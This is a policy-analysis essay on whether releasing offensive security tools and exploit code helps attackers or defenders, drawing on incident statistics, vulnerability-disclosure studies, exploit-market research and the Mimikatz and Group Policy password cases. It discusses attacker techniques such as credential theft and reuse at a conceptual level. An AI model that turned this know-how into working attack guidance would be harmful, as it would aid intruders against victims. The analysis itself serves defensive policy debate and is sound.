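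Hilt and Zahravi's evidence has a similar gap. They list 15 open-source tools that they say state-backed groups have used in recent years, including Metasploit, Mimikatz and Sliver, a command-and-control framework. For criminals they mostly give individual cases, such as a gang that used several open-source tools for email fraud against targets around the world. They describe attackers using a public project as it is, building their own software on top of it, or reading it to learn a technique, and only the first is really open to a novice.

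To work out which tools defenders should worry about, they searched GitHub for four types: tools for evading antivirus software, phishing, stealing passwords and controlling a network after breaking in. They found 1,949 projects that might need attention. They removed those that few GitHub users had marked as favourites, which left 1,122, then used a language model to screen the projects' descriptions, which left 292. They found signs of interest on criminal forums in 72 of these.

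About three quarters of the projects that reached the last step attracted no criminal interest that the researchers could find. They did not check the unpopular projects for criminal interest, and criminals can use a tool without discussing it, so the true number of projects that interest criminals is probably higher than 72. But a small number of tools probably accounts for most of the harm. Whether publishing tools is good or bad in general may therefore matter less than whether a researcher can tell in advance that a tool will be popular.

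### Published tools in recent intrusions

The share of intrusions that involve a published attack tool is hard to establish because companies usually report on individual tools and count different things. Elastic (2024) counted the alerts that its software raised on customers' computers. Mandiant counts the malware its investigators find when a victim calls them in. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases that the company handled between November 2024 and October 2025, 84% of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) covers only Mandiant's ransomware cases, and Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* ranks the tools that ransomware gangs used.

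Several of their figures concern Cobalt Strike, a commercial command-and-control framework that criminals mostly use in pirated copies. Its Beacon component runs on the compromised machine. Intruders use Impacket, a free library for working with network protocols, to move between machines.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic | Malware alerts, 2024 report | About 54% from OSTs, with Cobalt Strike alone at 27% |
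| Mandiant | Investigations, 2020 to 2025 | Beacon: 24%, 28%, 15%, 10%, 5%, 2% |
| Sadayappan and colleagues | Ransomware intrusions, 2025 | Beacon: about 2%, down from 11% in 2024 |
| Sophos | Tools seen in 661 cases | Impacket: 36% of all tools, with use up 83% in a year; Cobalt Strike barely in the top 35 |
| Cisco Talos | Ransomware, 2025 | Top three tools: RDP, PowerShell and PsExec |

Elastic found Cobalt Strike behind more than a quarter of malware attacks at around the time that Mandiant was finding it in 5% to 10% of investigations. One reason for the gap may be that Elastic's software raises an alert whether or not the attack succeeds, while Mandiant mainly sees intruders who got in. A company's own red team can also set off an alert. Finley (2025), reviewing Elastic's findings in *Elastic 2024 Global Threat Report*, noted that Elastic had reported a 31% increase in detections of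 one technique soon after improving its software's ability to detect it. Finley thought the improvement was a more likely cause than a change in what attackers did.

Mandiant and Sophos also seem to count tools differently. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, no single tool gets above 7%, not even PowerShell, which comes with every Windows computer. Sophos' figure for Impacket is 36%, but this gap doesn't show that Sophos' customers face a different kind of criminal.

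With those cautions, the data suggest that published attack tools are common in real break-ins, including those at small organisations, but so are ordinary administrative programs. RDP, which lets people operate a Windows computer remotely, and PowerShell are part of Windows, and PsExec is a free Microsoft utility. Mandiant found that commercial and legitimate tools were much more common than malware in its ransomware cases.

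These counts show that attackers used published tools, but not whether the attacks would have failed without them. To find out, we would need to compare similar attackers with and without access to a tool.

The decline of Cobalt Strike is a rough version of that comparison. Beacon appeared in 28% of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 and 2% in 2025. If it had been essential to ransomware gangs, ransomware would probably have declined too. But in 2025 gangs listed a record number of victims on the websites where they publish stolen data, almost 50% more than in 2024. Sadayappan and colleagues warn that these listings are a poor measure of the number of attacks, because gangs mostly list victims who refuse to pay, and fewer victims now pay. Still, there is little sign that using Beacon less hindered the gangs much.

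Sadayappan and colleagues saw several gangs move to other frameworks, including Mythic and AdaptixC2, rather than go back to writing their own tools. Mandiant, which describes AdaptixC2 as a publicly available testing framework, found its backdoor in 5% of ransomware cases, as often as it found the ransomware of Qilin, one of the two most active gangs. Criminals already have several frameworks to choose from, so releasing one more may do little harm, but all such releases together could do a lot. Supporters and critics of publication could therefore both be right, because supporters usually defend a single release while critics usually attack the whole practice.

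### Whether common tools get attackers caught

*Misconceptions* argues, more optimistically, that security companies study popular tools and write rules to detect them, so an attacker who downloads one has an easier job but is more likely to get caught. The author concedes that an attacker can avoid the added risk with "a modest investment" in changing the tool.

Detection should affect novices most, because they cannot alter a tool to avoid it. A detection rule would catch Litvak's least skilled groups, for example, who left identifying text in the code they copied. Hilt and Zahravi say that security products usually detect well-known projects when attackers use them unaltered. So detection may cancel out much of what a novice gains from a famous tool, at least against victims with decent security software. Moderately skilled criminals, who can alter a tool but would rather not write one,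 keep more of the gain.

Cobalt Strike's decline is consistent with this reply, although a campaign against pirated copies may also have contributed. But the decline was slow. Mandiant saw Beacon more often than any other malware for five years in a row, even though everyone in the industry knew about it. The decline may also be less complete than Mandiant's figures suggest, since Recorded Future (2026), a company that monitors criminal infrastructure, still ranked Beacon among the programs most often associated with post-exploitation activity in the first half of 2026.

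Impacket counts even more strongly against the reply. It needs the programming language Python to run, and Sophos points out that most organisations could block Python on ordinary office computers. Attackers' use of Impacket still rose by 83% in a year, although the tool is popular and has this obvious weakness.

Less famous tools may escape detection for a long time. Hilt and Zahravi followed one that runs programs on Linux computers without saving them to disk. People shared it on Twitter and Telegram in November 2021. In the first publicly reported attack with it, in July 2023, criminals mined cryptocurrency on other people's cloud servers. Hilt and Zahravi later found more mining attacks that used the same method, and no security product detected them at the time, even though defenders had had well over a year to study the code.

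They also counted the GitHub projects for evading security products, disguising code or loading malware, and found 96 for 2012 and 1,345 for 2023. Security companies can write good detection rules for the ten most popular tools, but probably not for all of these projects, and an attacker needs only one that they have missed.

The reply also depends on victims having someone to read the alerts. Miessler cites a 2018 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 35% of 3,160 organisations with a chief information officer had no security staff. The share is presumably higher among organisations too small to have such an officer. Bejtlich's argument is about these victims, and a detection rule helps them only if their antivirus software applies it automatically.

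### What criminals can buy instead

Another reply is that less capable attackers could get what they need from other criminals. If a researcher keeps a tool private, an attacker can buy something similar on the black market, so releasing the tool helps the attacker only to the extent that it is cheaper or better.

This is clearly true for some parts of an attack. Ransomware groups rent their software to "affiliates", who carry out the break-ins and share the proceeds, so affiliates do not need a security researcher to publish ransomware. Sophos found that the five most common brands, all of which work this way, accounted for 51% of its ransomware cases. Affiliates can also buy access to networks that others have already broken into. Among Mandiant's ransomware cases where investigators could tell how the attack began, 30% started from access that a different group had already gained, double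 the 2024 share.

There is less evidence that the black market could replace the tools intruders use between getting in and demanding a ransom. Malwarebytes' *VideoBytes* (2020), discussing Litvak's research, says that the testing tools criminals use are better than what they can get on the black market. That is a short comment rather than a product test, but it fits what gangs do. Gangs that already rent their ransomware and buy their access could presumably buy a command-and-control framework too, but many download one instead.

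Buying also requires money and contacts, which beginners may not have. Sadayappan and colleagues report that after years of arrests and leaks, ransomware groups have become more careful about whom they accept as affiliates. Akira, one of the two most active groups in 2025, does not advertise for affiliates publicly. Someone with no reputation can download a testing framework in minutes but may struggle to join such a gang.

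Some criminal products also contain published code. The final stage of the malware used against the cryptocurrency industry was a modified version of an open-source program for stealing data. If criminals' software depends on public projects, it would be worse or more expensive without them, so today's black market is not a reliable guide to what attackers would have had if nobody had published anything.

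The software already on victims' computers may be a better substitute. The three tools Cisco Talos reports as most common are all ordinary Microsoft programs, which attackers would still have under any policy on publishing attack tools. Intruders have to learn to use these programs, and a published framework saves them some of that learning. But a published tool adds less when an attacker can already do more with PowerShell and a stolen password.

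### Access and motive

In Thompson's own scheme, an attack needs motive, opportunity and capability. *Misconceptions* also concludes from this that giving more capability to attackers who lack motive or opportunity achieves nothing.

A gang might be able to get into 30 networks a year but have the skill and time to carry out attacks in only 20 of them. A tool that let it attack 50 would raise the number of attacks only to 30, because the gang couldn't get into any more networks. If it could get into only 20, the tool would add no attacks. The gang of five in the earlier example would likewise need to be able to break into 50 companies to make full use of its extra staff.

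The most relevant data come from Sophos, which traced 67% of its cases to identity problems, such as stolen passwords, guessed passwords and phishing, and only 16% to attackers exploiting software flaws. Exploit code cannot have made much difference to how attackers got in in the identity cases. Mandiant's figures are less favourable to the reply, since exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32% of the cases where Mandiant could identify how attackers got in.

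But the use of stolen passwords does not show that access is scarce. In 59% of Sophos' cases, the victim had not properly set up multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. That suggests attackers had plenty of opportunities. Once they have logged in, they still need to find valuable data and reach other machines, and Impacket and the command-and-control frameworks help them do this. If access is plentiful, tools for using it become more valuable to a criminal.

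Some attackers may also be getting those passwords with published tools. Hilt and Zahravi counted 2,519 new phishing projects on GitHub in 2023, up from 540 in 2018, and 1,767 new projects on stealing information, up from 396. Nobody seems to have measured how many stolen passwords come from such projects, so the fact that a case began with a stolen password does not rule out the use of published tools.

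Hardly any evidence exists on motive. Incident reports describe people who wanted to attack and at least partly succeeded. They leave out people who were able to attack but had no wish to, as well as those who wanted to attack but couldn't. Critics would need to know the size of this last group to work out how many new attackers a release creates.

What criminals pay for may be the best evidence that access is scarcer than tools. Mandiant found gangs bribing employees and contractors for their passwords in 2025, while the same kinds of gangs got many of their tools free. But the tools are free partly because researchers publish them, so their price doesn't show how scarce they would be if researchers stopped.

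## What happens to attacks after exploit code is published

Exploit code is easier to study than a general tool because each exploit targets one flaw. Researchers can find out when the flaw became public, when the vendor released a patch, when somebody posted working code and when attacks began. Attacks tend to start sooner and spread further when exploit code is public, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the code.

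### Four dates

Most studies start from the CVE List, a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number and a publication date. Researchers take the date of the patch from the vendor's announcement, and the date of the first public exploit code from collections such as Exploit-DB, Metasploit and GitHub. The date of the first attack is the hardest to establish, because researchers see the attack only if it reaches one of their sensors, which are usually security products on customers' networks or decoy machines. These sensors also record attempts rather than break-ins. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) counted every recorded attempt, even if it failed or the target did not have the flaw.

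The Windows flaw CVE-2018-8440 illustrates why it matters whether exploit code or a patch comes out first. Somebody published a proof of concept on 27 August 2018, and Microsoft did not release a patch until 11 September. *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) cites the flaw as a case where public code led to attacks within two days.

Someone who knew only that the first attack came nearly two weeks before the patch might think a skilled group had found the flaw independently. The date the exploit code was published makes it much more likely that the attackers got it from the internet. If the attacks had begun on 20 August, the code could not have caused them, and publishing it might have helped by alerting defenders. If the code had come out a month after the patch, it would not have worked against anyone who had installed the patch promptly.

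The events in a flaw's history can happen in many different orders. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* covers 473 flaws from the 2019 CVE List that attackers had tried to exploit by mid-2020. The most common sequence of events accounted for only 16% of these flaws, and there were more than 100 other sequences. Kenna, which sells software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, commissioned the analysis from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm.

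### Whether attackers wait for public code

Most flaws never get public exploit code. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,807 flaws over six years and found that about 4.1% had public code within a year. When code did appear, the median delay was two days, and many owners have hardly begun to patch by then. Some very late exploits pulled the mean up to 91 days.

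Counts of published exploits depend on where researchers look. Jacobs and colleagues found 1,591 exploits posted on GitHub in 2022, compared with 196 on Exploit-DB and 94 in Metasploit, so a count that left out GitHub would miss most new exploits.

In Kenna's 2019 sample, attacks began before anyone had published exploit code in only about 21% of cases. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, got a very different result. They ran decoy servers on Amazon's cloud from March 2021 to March 2023, cycling through about five million internet addresses, and recorded attacks on 63 newly disclosed flaws. The flaw was public before the first recorded attack in 90% of cases, but information on how to exploit it was public by then in only 39%. So for about half the flaws, the first recorded attack came after the flaw was disclosed but before there was public information on how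 to exploit it.

The gap between the two studies is probably due largely to how they detected attacks. Kenna relied heavily on security products that recognise an attack only once somebody has written a signature for it, and public exploit code is one source for those signatures. Kenna would therefore have missed most attacks that came before the signature. Pauley and colleagues stored all the traffic their servers received and searched it later, using signatures written after the traffic arrived. Their method is better for finding early attacks, but their sample of 63 flaws is small and leans towards severe flaws that attackers can reach over the internet.

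The date of the first attack also mainly reflects what the fastest attacker can do. A capable group may work out an exploit from the announcement while thousands of others wait for someone to post one. Supporters of publication can fairly cite the 39% figure as evidence that the best attackers do not need public code, but it doesn't measure what other attackers do.

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* covers almost 60,000 flaws from 2017 to 2020. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, attackers had tried to exploit 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. So about two thirds of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit had no known public code, and four fifths of the flaws with public code had no recorded attacks. But among the flaws that attackers tried to exploit, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, at six times as many organisations, and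 so accounted for most of the attacks.

All these attacks took place before April 2023. Attackers probably wait less for public code now, if Bagnall is right that language models make it easier to work out an exploit from a patch.

### Faster attacks, but not more of them

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full disclosure of vulnerabilities, on lists such as Bugtraq, with limited disclosure. In limited disclosure, the finder reports the vulnerability to an organisation such as CERT, which tells the vendor first and the public later. The study examined announcements rather than exploit code, but an announcement on Bugtraq could include exploit details.

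The study used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms, all clients of one American security company, and matched them to a government database of flaws. According to a Temple University course summary, the alerts dated from 2006 and 2007, and the analysis included a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor raises the chance that a firm not yet attacked will be attacked on a given day.

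Full disclosure raised that chance, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. But the total number of attacks was about the same under full and limited disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws both started and ended sooner. In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra inferred that full disclosure had made defenders act sooner, since attackers give up on a flaw when attacks on it stop working. They declined to conclude that limited disclosure is better.

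*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, an earlier version of the study, predicted that full disclosure would start a race between attackers and defenders, and that defenders would do well enough for attacks to reach fewer firms, but attacks reached slightly more firms.

The same number of attacks can do different amounts of harm. If the attacks are spread over more firms, more firms are at risk of a break-in, and further attacks on a firm that has already lost its data may add little harm. However, if defenders did respond sooner, more of the attacks may have failed. Alerts do not show which attacks succeeded, so they cannot establish whether total harm changed.

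Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a bigger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. They suggested that attackers may concentrate on these periods because defenders are busy. If that is still true, immediate disclosure would be riskier in 2026, when maintainers are receiving several times as many reports as in 2024.

Patches can set off attacks too. Nandkumar, Arora and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that when a vendor patched a flaw the public had not known about, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. When the public already knew about the flaw, a patch reduced attacks, though they slowly rose again afterwards. Attackers can learn from a patch that a secret flaw exists. If exploit code comes out the day after such a patch, some of the rise in attacks that follows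 would have happened without the code.

### Code released before the patch

The two Kenna reports examine the most contentious kind of release, exploit code for a flaw that has no patch yet. In the 2019 sample, about 24% of the exploit code came out before the patch. Attacks on those flaws were an average of 47 days ahead of attacks on flaws where the patch came first. The later report, which covered more flaws with a longer follow-up, found a gap of 98 days. Kenna warned against reading too much into the change, because the gap grows with the length of the follow-up.

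The later report then tests two ways early exploit code might help defenders, one of which is by prompting them to fix flaws sooner. Organisations took longer to fix flaws whose code came out before the patch, averaging 63 days in the first year compared with 53 days for the others.

Early code might also make attacks seem to start earlier, without changing when they start, by helping security companies write signatures sooner. If so, detections should jump as soon as a signature goes out, because products would begin detecting attacks already under way. For 17% of flaws, somebody detected an attack on the signature's first day, but first-day detections made up less than 0.2% of all attack activity. Signatures also took longer to appear when the code came before the patch. Kenna concluded that early release helps attackers more than defenders, and even said it had ruled out every other explanation.

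Some of the 98 days may reflect slow patching rather than fast attackers, because Kenna timed attacks from the day of the patch. Suppose that somebody publishes exploit code on 1 January and attacks begin on 1 February. If the vendor patches on 15 January, the attacks start 17 days after the patch, but if the vendor takes until 1 April, they start two months before it. The attackers do the same thing in both cases, although in the second, people are under attack for two months without a patch.

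The flaws may also differ in other ways. Researchers sometimes publish early because a vendor has ignored them, and a vendor that ignores researchers may also make products that are hard to update. That could explain the ten extra days even if early publication slowed nobody down. Even so, Kenna's figures weaken the argument that releasing code before a patch gets flaws fixed faster, because no such benefit appeared in the records of nearly 500 organisations.

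### Predicting attacks

Jacobs and colleagues built the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates each day how likely it is that someone will try to exploit each flaw on the CVE List in the next 30 days. Defenders use this free system to decide what to patch first. The model uses 1,477 pieces of information about each flaw, including its type, its vendor, how often people mention it on Twitter and whether exploit code is public. The researchers trained it on records of attempted attacks and tested it on data from a later month.

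Published exploit code contributed more to the predictions than any other category of information. But the most useful single item was the number of references in a flaw's CVE entry, meaning links to advisories, discussions and the like. This number is probably useful because it reflects how much attention a flaw is getting, since adding a link presumably does not cause attacks. Exploit code may be useful partly because it also reflects attention.

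About 60.5% of the flaws that had a Metasploit module at the start of December 2022 drew at least one attempted attack during the month, compared with about 4% of all flaws. Critics would expect this, because the code in a module has already been debugged and packaged for easy use. However, Metasploit's developers have good reason to pick flaws that are worth attacking, and some of the traffic probably came from testers running Metasploit. Jacobs and colleagues could not separate testers and researchers from criminals, though they doubted that testers and researchers made up much of the total. About 85% of the flaws that drew attacks that month had no Metasploit module.

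Suciu and colleagues tried to predict which flaws would get a functional exploit, one that achieves everything an attacker could want from the flaw. The existence of a proof of concept was a poor predictor, because many only crash the program and take real work to turn into an attack. The content of the code was more informative. If the proof of concept was complicated, a full exploit was likely to be complicated too. This fits Moore's complaint about the state of public exploit code, and it is a reason to distrust any average effect of "publishing exploit code". Such an average combines scripts that only crash a program with finished attacks, so it probably understates the effect of the finished attacks.

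### What criminals paid for

If criminals could not get exploits free, some would buy them. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied this trade from inside a Russian forum, after spending about six months building an identity its administrators would accept. Between 2010 and 2017, sellers there offered 89 exploits for 57 flaws, counting only those the sellers identified by CVE number. Packages of standalone exploits cost about $3,000 on average. Customers could also rent exploit kits, which attack visitors to a web page, for a median of $400.

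These flaws were already public, but half of the exploits reached the forum more than 93 days after the flaw was published. For public code, Householder and colleagues found a median of two days. The two studies cover different flaws, and some sellers may have started from public code themselves. Still, the gap suggests that free code could give an ordinary criminal customer an exploit about three months sooner than the forum did. That advantage was shrinking, since sellers were getting faster by roughly 30% a year.

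A seller on one forum wanted $3,000 for a Windows exploit, but the administrators blocked the sale. They said that the exploit was public, "if not today, tomorrow", and that the forum did not allow such sales. Publication had presumably cost the seller $3,000 and saved each potential customer the same amount. Whether this helps defenders depends on how many people would have paid. If a release ruins the business of a seller with five customers but gives the exploit to 500 people who could not have afforded it, defenders are worse off.

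Allodi has some evidence that price affects whether an exploit is widely used. Symantec, a security company, had recorded widespread attacks using 66 of the 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year. In Allodi's regression, exploits in a package that was twice as expensive had about half the odds of being among the 66. If high prices deter attackers, free exploits should lead to more attacks. But sellers might charge more for exploits that suit only a few buyers, which would produce the same pattern. Allodi says the study does not establish cause, and the estimate is rough because only 12 exploits were missing from Symantec's records.

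### Dangerous flaws attract everyone

Fifty-seven flaws in seven years is a tiny share of the tens of thousands on the CVE List. Criminals want flaws in popular software that reliably give them control of the machine. People who publish exploits prefer similar flaws, because breaking into widely used software earns them more recognition. Flaws with public code would therefore attract more attacks than other flaws even if no attacker ever read the code.

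In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 flaws are attractive to attackers and the other 900 are dull. Attackers use 40% of the attractive flaws and 2% of the dull ones, and they ignore published code. Researchers publish code for 50 flaws of each kind.

| Invented example | Flaws | Flaws attackers use |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive, with code | 50 | 20 |
| Dull, with code | 50 | 1 |
| **All with code** | **100** | **21 (21%)** |
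| Attractive, without code | 50 | 20 |
| Dull, without code | 850 | 17 |
| **All without code** | **900** | **37 (4%)** |

Attackers could be five times as likely to use a flaw with public code even if the code had no effect. In Kenna's data from 2017 to 2020, attackers used about 20% of flaws with public code and 2.6% of those without, a ratio of nearly eight. Nobody can tell from that ratio alone how much of the difference comes from publication.

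Attacks can also lead to exploit code, when they make a flaw famous and researchers then write exploits for it. The first Kenna report discusses a similar problem in working out cause and effect. It notes a sharp rise in exploit code around the day of the patch, and suggests that this was probably because people on all sides had realised at the same time that the flaw was important, rather than because one caused the other.

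Comparing similar flaws removes some of the difficulty. Kenna repeated its comparison of attack activity using only flaws that let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, which are among the most valuable. The gap between flaws with and without public exploit code grew from nearly 15 times to nearly 30. It should have shrunk if public code mattered only because exploit writers prefer this type of flaw. However, the group still includes both flaws in Windows and flaws in products that hardly anyone has installed, so product popularity could account for much of the remaining gap.

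Kenna's comparison of code released before and after the patch is better in this respect, because every flaw in it was interesting enough for somebody to write an exploit, but it has the timing problem. Mitra and Ransbotham could adjust for recorded differences between flaws, and their study is probably the best guide to the total number of attacks. It found no increase, but it covers announcements rather than code, and its attack data are nearly twenty years old. Both comparisons suggest that early release brings attacks forward. The evidence that it also increases their total number is much weaker.

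A single well-documented case can sometimes provide better evidence of cause than data on thousands of flaws, if investigators can tie the attack to the published code. CVE-2018-8440 allows a rough guess at what would have happened if the researcher had described the flaw on 27 August but kept the code private. Microsoft released a patch 15 days later, while the specialists in Ablon and Bogart's study typically needed 22 days to write an exploit. A fast team might still have finished an exploit before the patch, but a less skilled attacker would almost certainly have been too late to reach anyone who patched promptly.

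## What defenders gain from a public release

Supporters of publication argue that releasing offensive tools and exploits also prevents harm, because testers, detection teams, software vendors, managers and newcomers all learn from them. These groups learn different things, and not all of them need a public release.

### Finding weaknesses and catching intruders

A tester who has an intruder's tools can try them on a client's network before an intruder does. Suppose a tool shows that anyone who takes over a receptionist's computer can reach the payroll server. If the client changes the settings that allow this, intruders with other tools can't use that route either. Skilled testers are scarce, so a tool that saves them time lets them check more networks. A large testing firm can write its own software, so public tools matter most to small firms and to companies that test themselves.

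Detection teams need to know what an attack looks like on their own equipment. They run the released tool in a lab, record the traces it leaves, write a rule to recognise them, and run the tool again to check the rule. They could draft the rule from a written description, but they couldn't test it properly without working code.

A detection rule based on a publicly released tool may recognise that tool rather than what it does. According to the *MimiKatz* entry in Malpedia, a malware catalogue, security products detect and delete the password-stealing tool Mimikatz in most cases. But an intruder who has stolen a password can log in with it. In *Mitigating Pass-the-Hash (PtH) Attacks and Other Credential Theft Techniques*, Jungles, Margosis and colleagues (2012) warned Microsoft's customers that such activity "will appear as normal logons" in their records, so defenders who miss the theft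 may also miss everything the intruder does afterwards.

### Mimikatz

Mimikatz is supporters' best-known example of a tool that led a vendor to fix a design it had tolerated. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Mimikatz The Finest in Post Exploitation* (2021), Benjamin Delpy wrote it in 2007 to demonstrate a weakness in how Windows handles passwords, and later released it to prove that Microsoft needed to fix that weakness. ADSecurity's *The History of Active Directory Security* dates the first version to May 2011.

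The weakness comes from single sign-on, the feature that lets people open their email and shared files without retyping their password. To provide it, Windows has to keep proof of the user's identity on the computer, such as the password itself or a hash, a value that Windows calculates from the password and accepts in its place. An intruder who gains administrator rights on one machine can copy these credentials and use them to log in to others. If an administrator of the whole network has signed in to the first machine, the intruder may be able to take over the network. Microsoft could not remove the weakness with an ordinary patch, because single sign-on depends on keeping credentials.

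IBM's Fussell recalled that state intruders adopted Mimikatz almost at once, and Malpedia lists the espionage groups APT10 and APT32 and the criminal gang Anunak among the tool's users. Joe Bialek released a PowerShell version in October 2013. Jungles and colleagues had already thanked him as a contributor from Microsoft's Office 365 security team. In 2021 the Center for Internet Security still described Mimikatz as popular with testers and intruders, partly because it was easy to use and Delpy kept updating it. The updates let defenders test each new version of Windows, but they also keep the tool working for intruders.

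Customers could do little at first. In August 2013, Secure Ideas' *Defending Against Pass-the-Hash (PtH) Attacks* reported that most Windows administrators had seen the reuse of stolen hashes as "an indefensible risk that must be accepted". In *Pass the Hash and Other Credential Theft and Reuse*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Jungles (2013) rated smart cards, one of the obvious defences, as taking a lot of effort for minimal effect.

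Microsoft began with advice from Jungles and colleagues, who told administrators to keep their most powerful accounts off ordinary workstations, since an intruder can't steal a credential from a machine where nobody has used it. Windows 8.1 then stopped keeping certain kinds of password data in memory and cleared credentials when a user logged off. It could also shield the Local Security Authority (LSA), the part of Windows that checks and holds credentials, from other programs. Microsoft (2014) extended several of these changes to older versions of Windows, but Microsoft (2016) noted that one old component still stored readable passwords after that update unless administrators disabled it.

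A stronger protection, Credential Guard, keeps some credentials in an isolated area that even malware with administrator rights can't read. It first appeared in Windows 10 Enterprise and Windows Server 2016, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft Windows Credential Guard*.

| Date | Time since Mimikatz's release | Protection | Machines covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | 1 year 7 months | Advice on accounts and settings | Those whose administrators followed it |
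| July 2013 | 2 years 2 months | Fewer stored credentials, optional LSA protection | Windows 8.1 |
| May 2014 | 3 years | Several of the same changes | Windows 7, Windows 8 and servers |
| 2015 | 4 years | Credential Guard, optional | Windows 10 Enterprise |
| Late 2022 | 11 years | Credential Guard and LSA protection on by default | Qualifying business machines with Windows 11 |
| May 2024 | 13 years | LSA protection on by default | New consumer machines |

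Even the later protections left out many machines. Microsoft's *Credential Guard overview* lists hardware and licence requirements that exclude the Pro edition of Windows. On Poulsen's event page for Microsoft customers, Matthew Palko of Microsoft explained in October 2022 that LSA protection would be on by default only after a clean installation, so companies that upgraded existing machines did not get it automatically. In *New Windows 11 features strengthen security to address evolving cyberthreat landscape* (2024), Microsoft likewise announced LSA protection for new consumer devices.

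Delpy's share of the credit is harder to establish. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* credits Mimikatz with prompting LSA protection and eventually Credential Guard. There is good evidence for the claim about LSA protection. Jungles based his table of the credentials Windows kept in memory on one Delpy had posted on Twitter, and said LSA protection would "block current tools". Microsoft's engineers had clearly studied the public tools and designed at least one defence against them.

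But Microsoft said it acted because intruders were attacking its customers. Its blog post introducing the 2012 advice, *Mitigating Pass the Hash Attacks*, reported a growing number of targeted attacks, many of which reused stolen hashes. If Mimikatz made those attacks easier, its release helped bring about the fix, but partly by creating victims. Anyone who counts the new protections as a benefit of the release should also count those victims' losses as a harm.

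Delpy had Mimikatz for about four years before releasing it, and Microsoft added the main protections only afterwards. This is weak evidence that publicity was necessary, because attacks were also increasing by then. Windows Credential Editor, another public tool, could also steal credentials, so Microsoft might have acted without Mimikatz. Public tools probably deserve much of the credit for the 2013 changes, and Mimikatz a large share of that. Microsoft later turned on Credential Guard for all eligible users, but by then eleven years of attacks had given it many other reasons to do so.

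### Passwords in Group Policy

In a second case, the weakness was easier to remove. Windows let administrators set passwords on many computers at once through Group Policy Preferences. The feature encrypted the passwords with a key that Microsoft had published in its documentation, and stored them in a file that every user on the network could read. Anyone with a basic understanding of cryptography could recover the passwords in a few minutes, according to Microsoft's *(Don’t) Set or Save Passwords Using Group Policy Preferences*.

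Publishing a tool to decrypt passwords stored in Windows Group Policy Preferences gave skilled attackers almost nothing, but it helped people who couldn't have done the decryption themselves. ADSecurity's history lists a May 2012 post on the problem by Chris Campbell. Windows already warned administrators who stored passwords this way, but Microsoft didn't remove the option until May 2014. Microsoft's *MS14-025* (2014) explained that abuse of the feature had become one of the most common ways for intruders to gain more control of a network, and that Metasploit and PowerSploit made it easy. As with Mimikatz, Microsoft acted after public tools had made a known weakness easy to exploit and attacks had become common.

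The update stopped administrators from storing new passwords but left old ones in place, because Microsoft didn't want to disrupt networks that relied on them. Administrators had to find and delete the existing passwords themselves. More than a year later, US-CERT's *Required Group Policy Preference Actions for Microsoft Security Bulletin MS14-025* (2015), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, reported that intruders were still exploiting passwords that administrators had not cleared.

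### Convincing managers and training newcomers

Security staff often know about a weakness but can't get the money to fix it. The security blog Low Orbit Security argues that people don't feel a danger is real until they see an attack, even though a paper or a risk score can describe it more cheaply. For example, a company's leaders would find it hard to ignore a tester who opened the chief executive's email in a meeting.

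The credit-reporting company Equifax shows how little a written warning can achieve. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, recount that an audit found eight deficiencies in how the company installed patches. Equifax did not act on the recommendations in time, and years later, in 2017, intruders stole records on about 148 million Americans. But an attack of similar size on its direct competitor Experian, a few years before the breach, didn't prompt Equifax to fix its problems either. If seeing an attack does persuade managers, it may have to be an attack on their own network.

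A tester needs a working tool to demonstrate an attack, but the tool doesn't have to be public. Publication does help the tester persuade a manager who doubts that anyone would carry out the attack, because anyone with an internet connection can now get the tool. But this argument is persuasive partly because the release made an attack more likely. Even if the manager then acts to prevent one, the company is not necessarily safer than it was before the release.

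People entering the profession benefit more directly from tools being public. According to the 2019 outline of the arguments, free code lets people without money or connections learn modern techniques, and they can show employers their skills by publishing their own. Over time this should give defenders more skilled staff. Murphy and Stone describe a substantial shortage of such staff in many countries.

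Criminals also learn from the same code. Murphy and Stone suggest that well-paid software jobs draw people with the right skills away from crime, but that crime is more attractive where the local technology industry is small. Free training may therefore produce mostly defenders in one country and more criminals in another. Learners may not need the newest tools, however, because someone practising on a deliberately vulnerable machine can learn a great deal from a tool that no longer works against an up-to-date network.

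### Mudge's "security conversation"

Raphael Mudge, who created Cobalt Strike, makes a case for publication that doesn't depend on any one of these benefits. In *Security Conversation*, he argues that researchers who publish attack techniques are taking part in a conversation about how technology fails and what defenders should do about it. He says they need to publish details, and often tools, because some ideas are hard to grasp without a demonstration.

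He admits that criminals and state intruders adopt researchers' code, and deliberately does not address whether the value of security testing outweighs this. He points out that testing firms have a commercial reason to keep their methods secret. In his view, openness is needed for discussing new techniques, and the people who matter most in that discussion may be "the five people in the world" who understand a technique and can do something about it. He thinks it is unfair to demand proof of a tool's value before its release, because the researcher may not know who those people are. He accepts "short-term pain" while defenders catch up.

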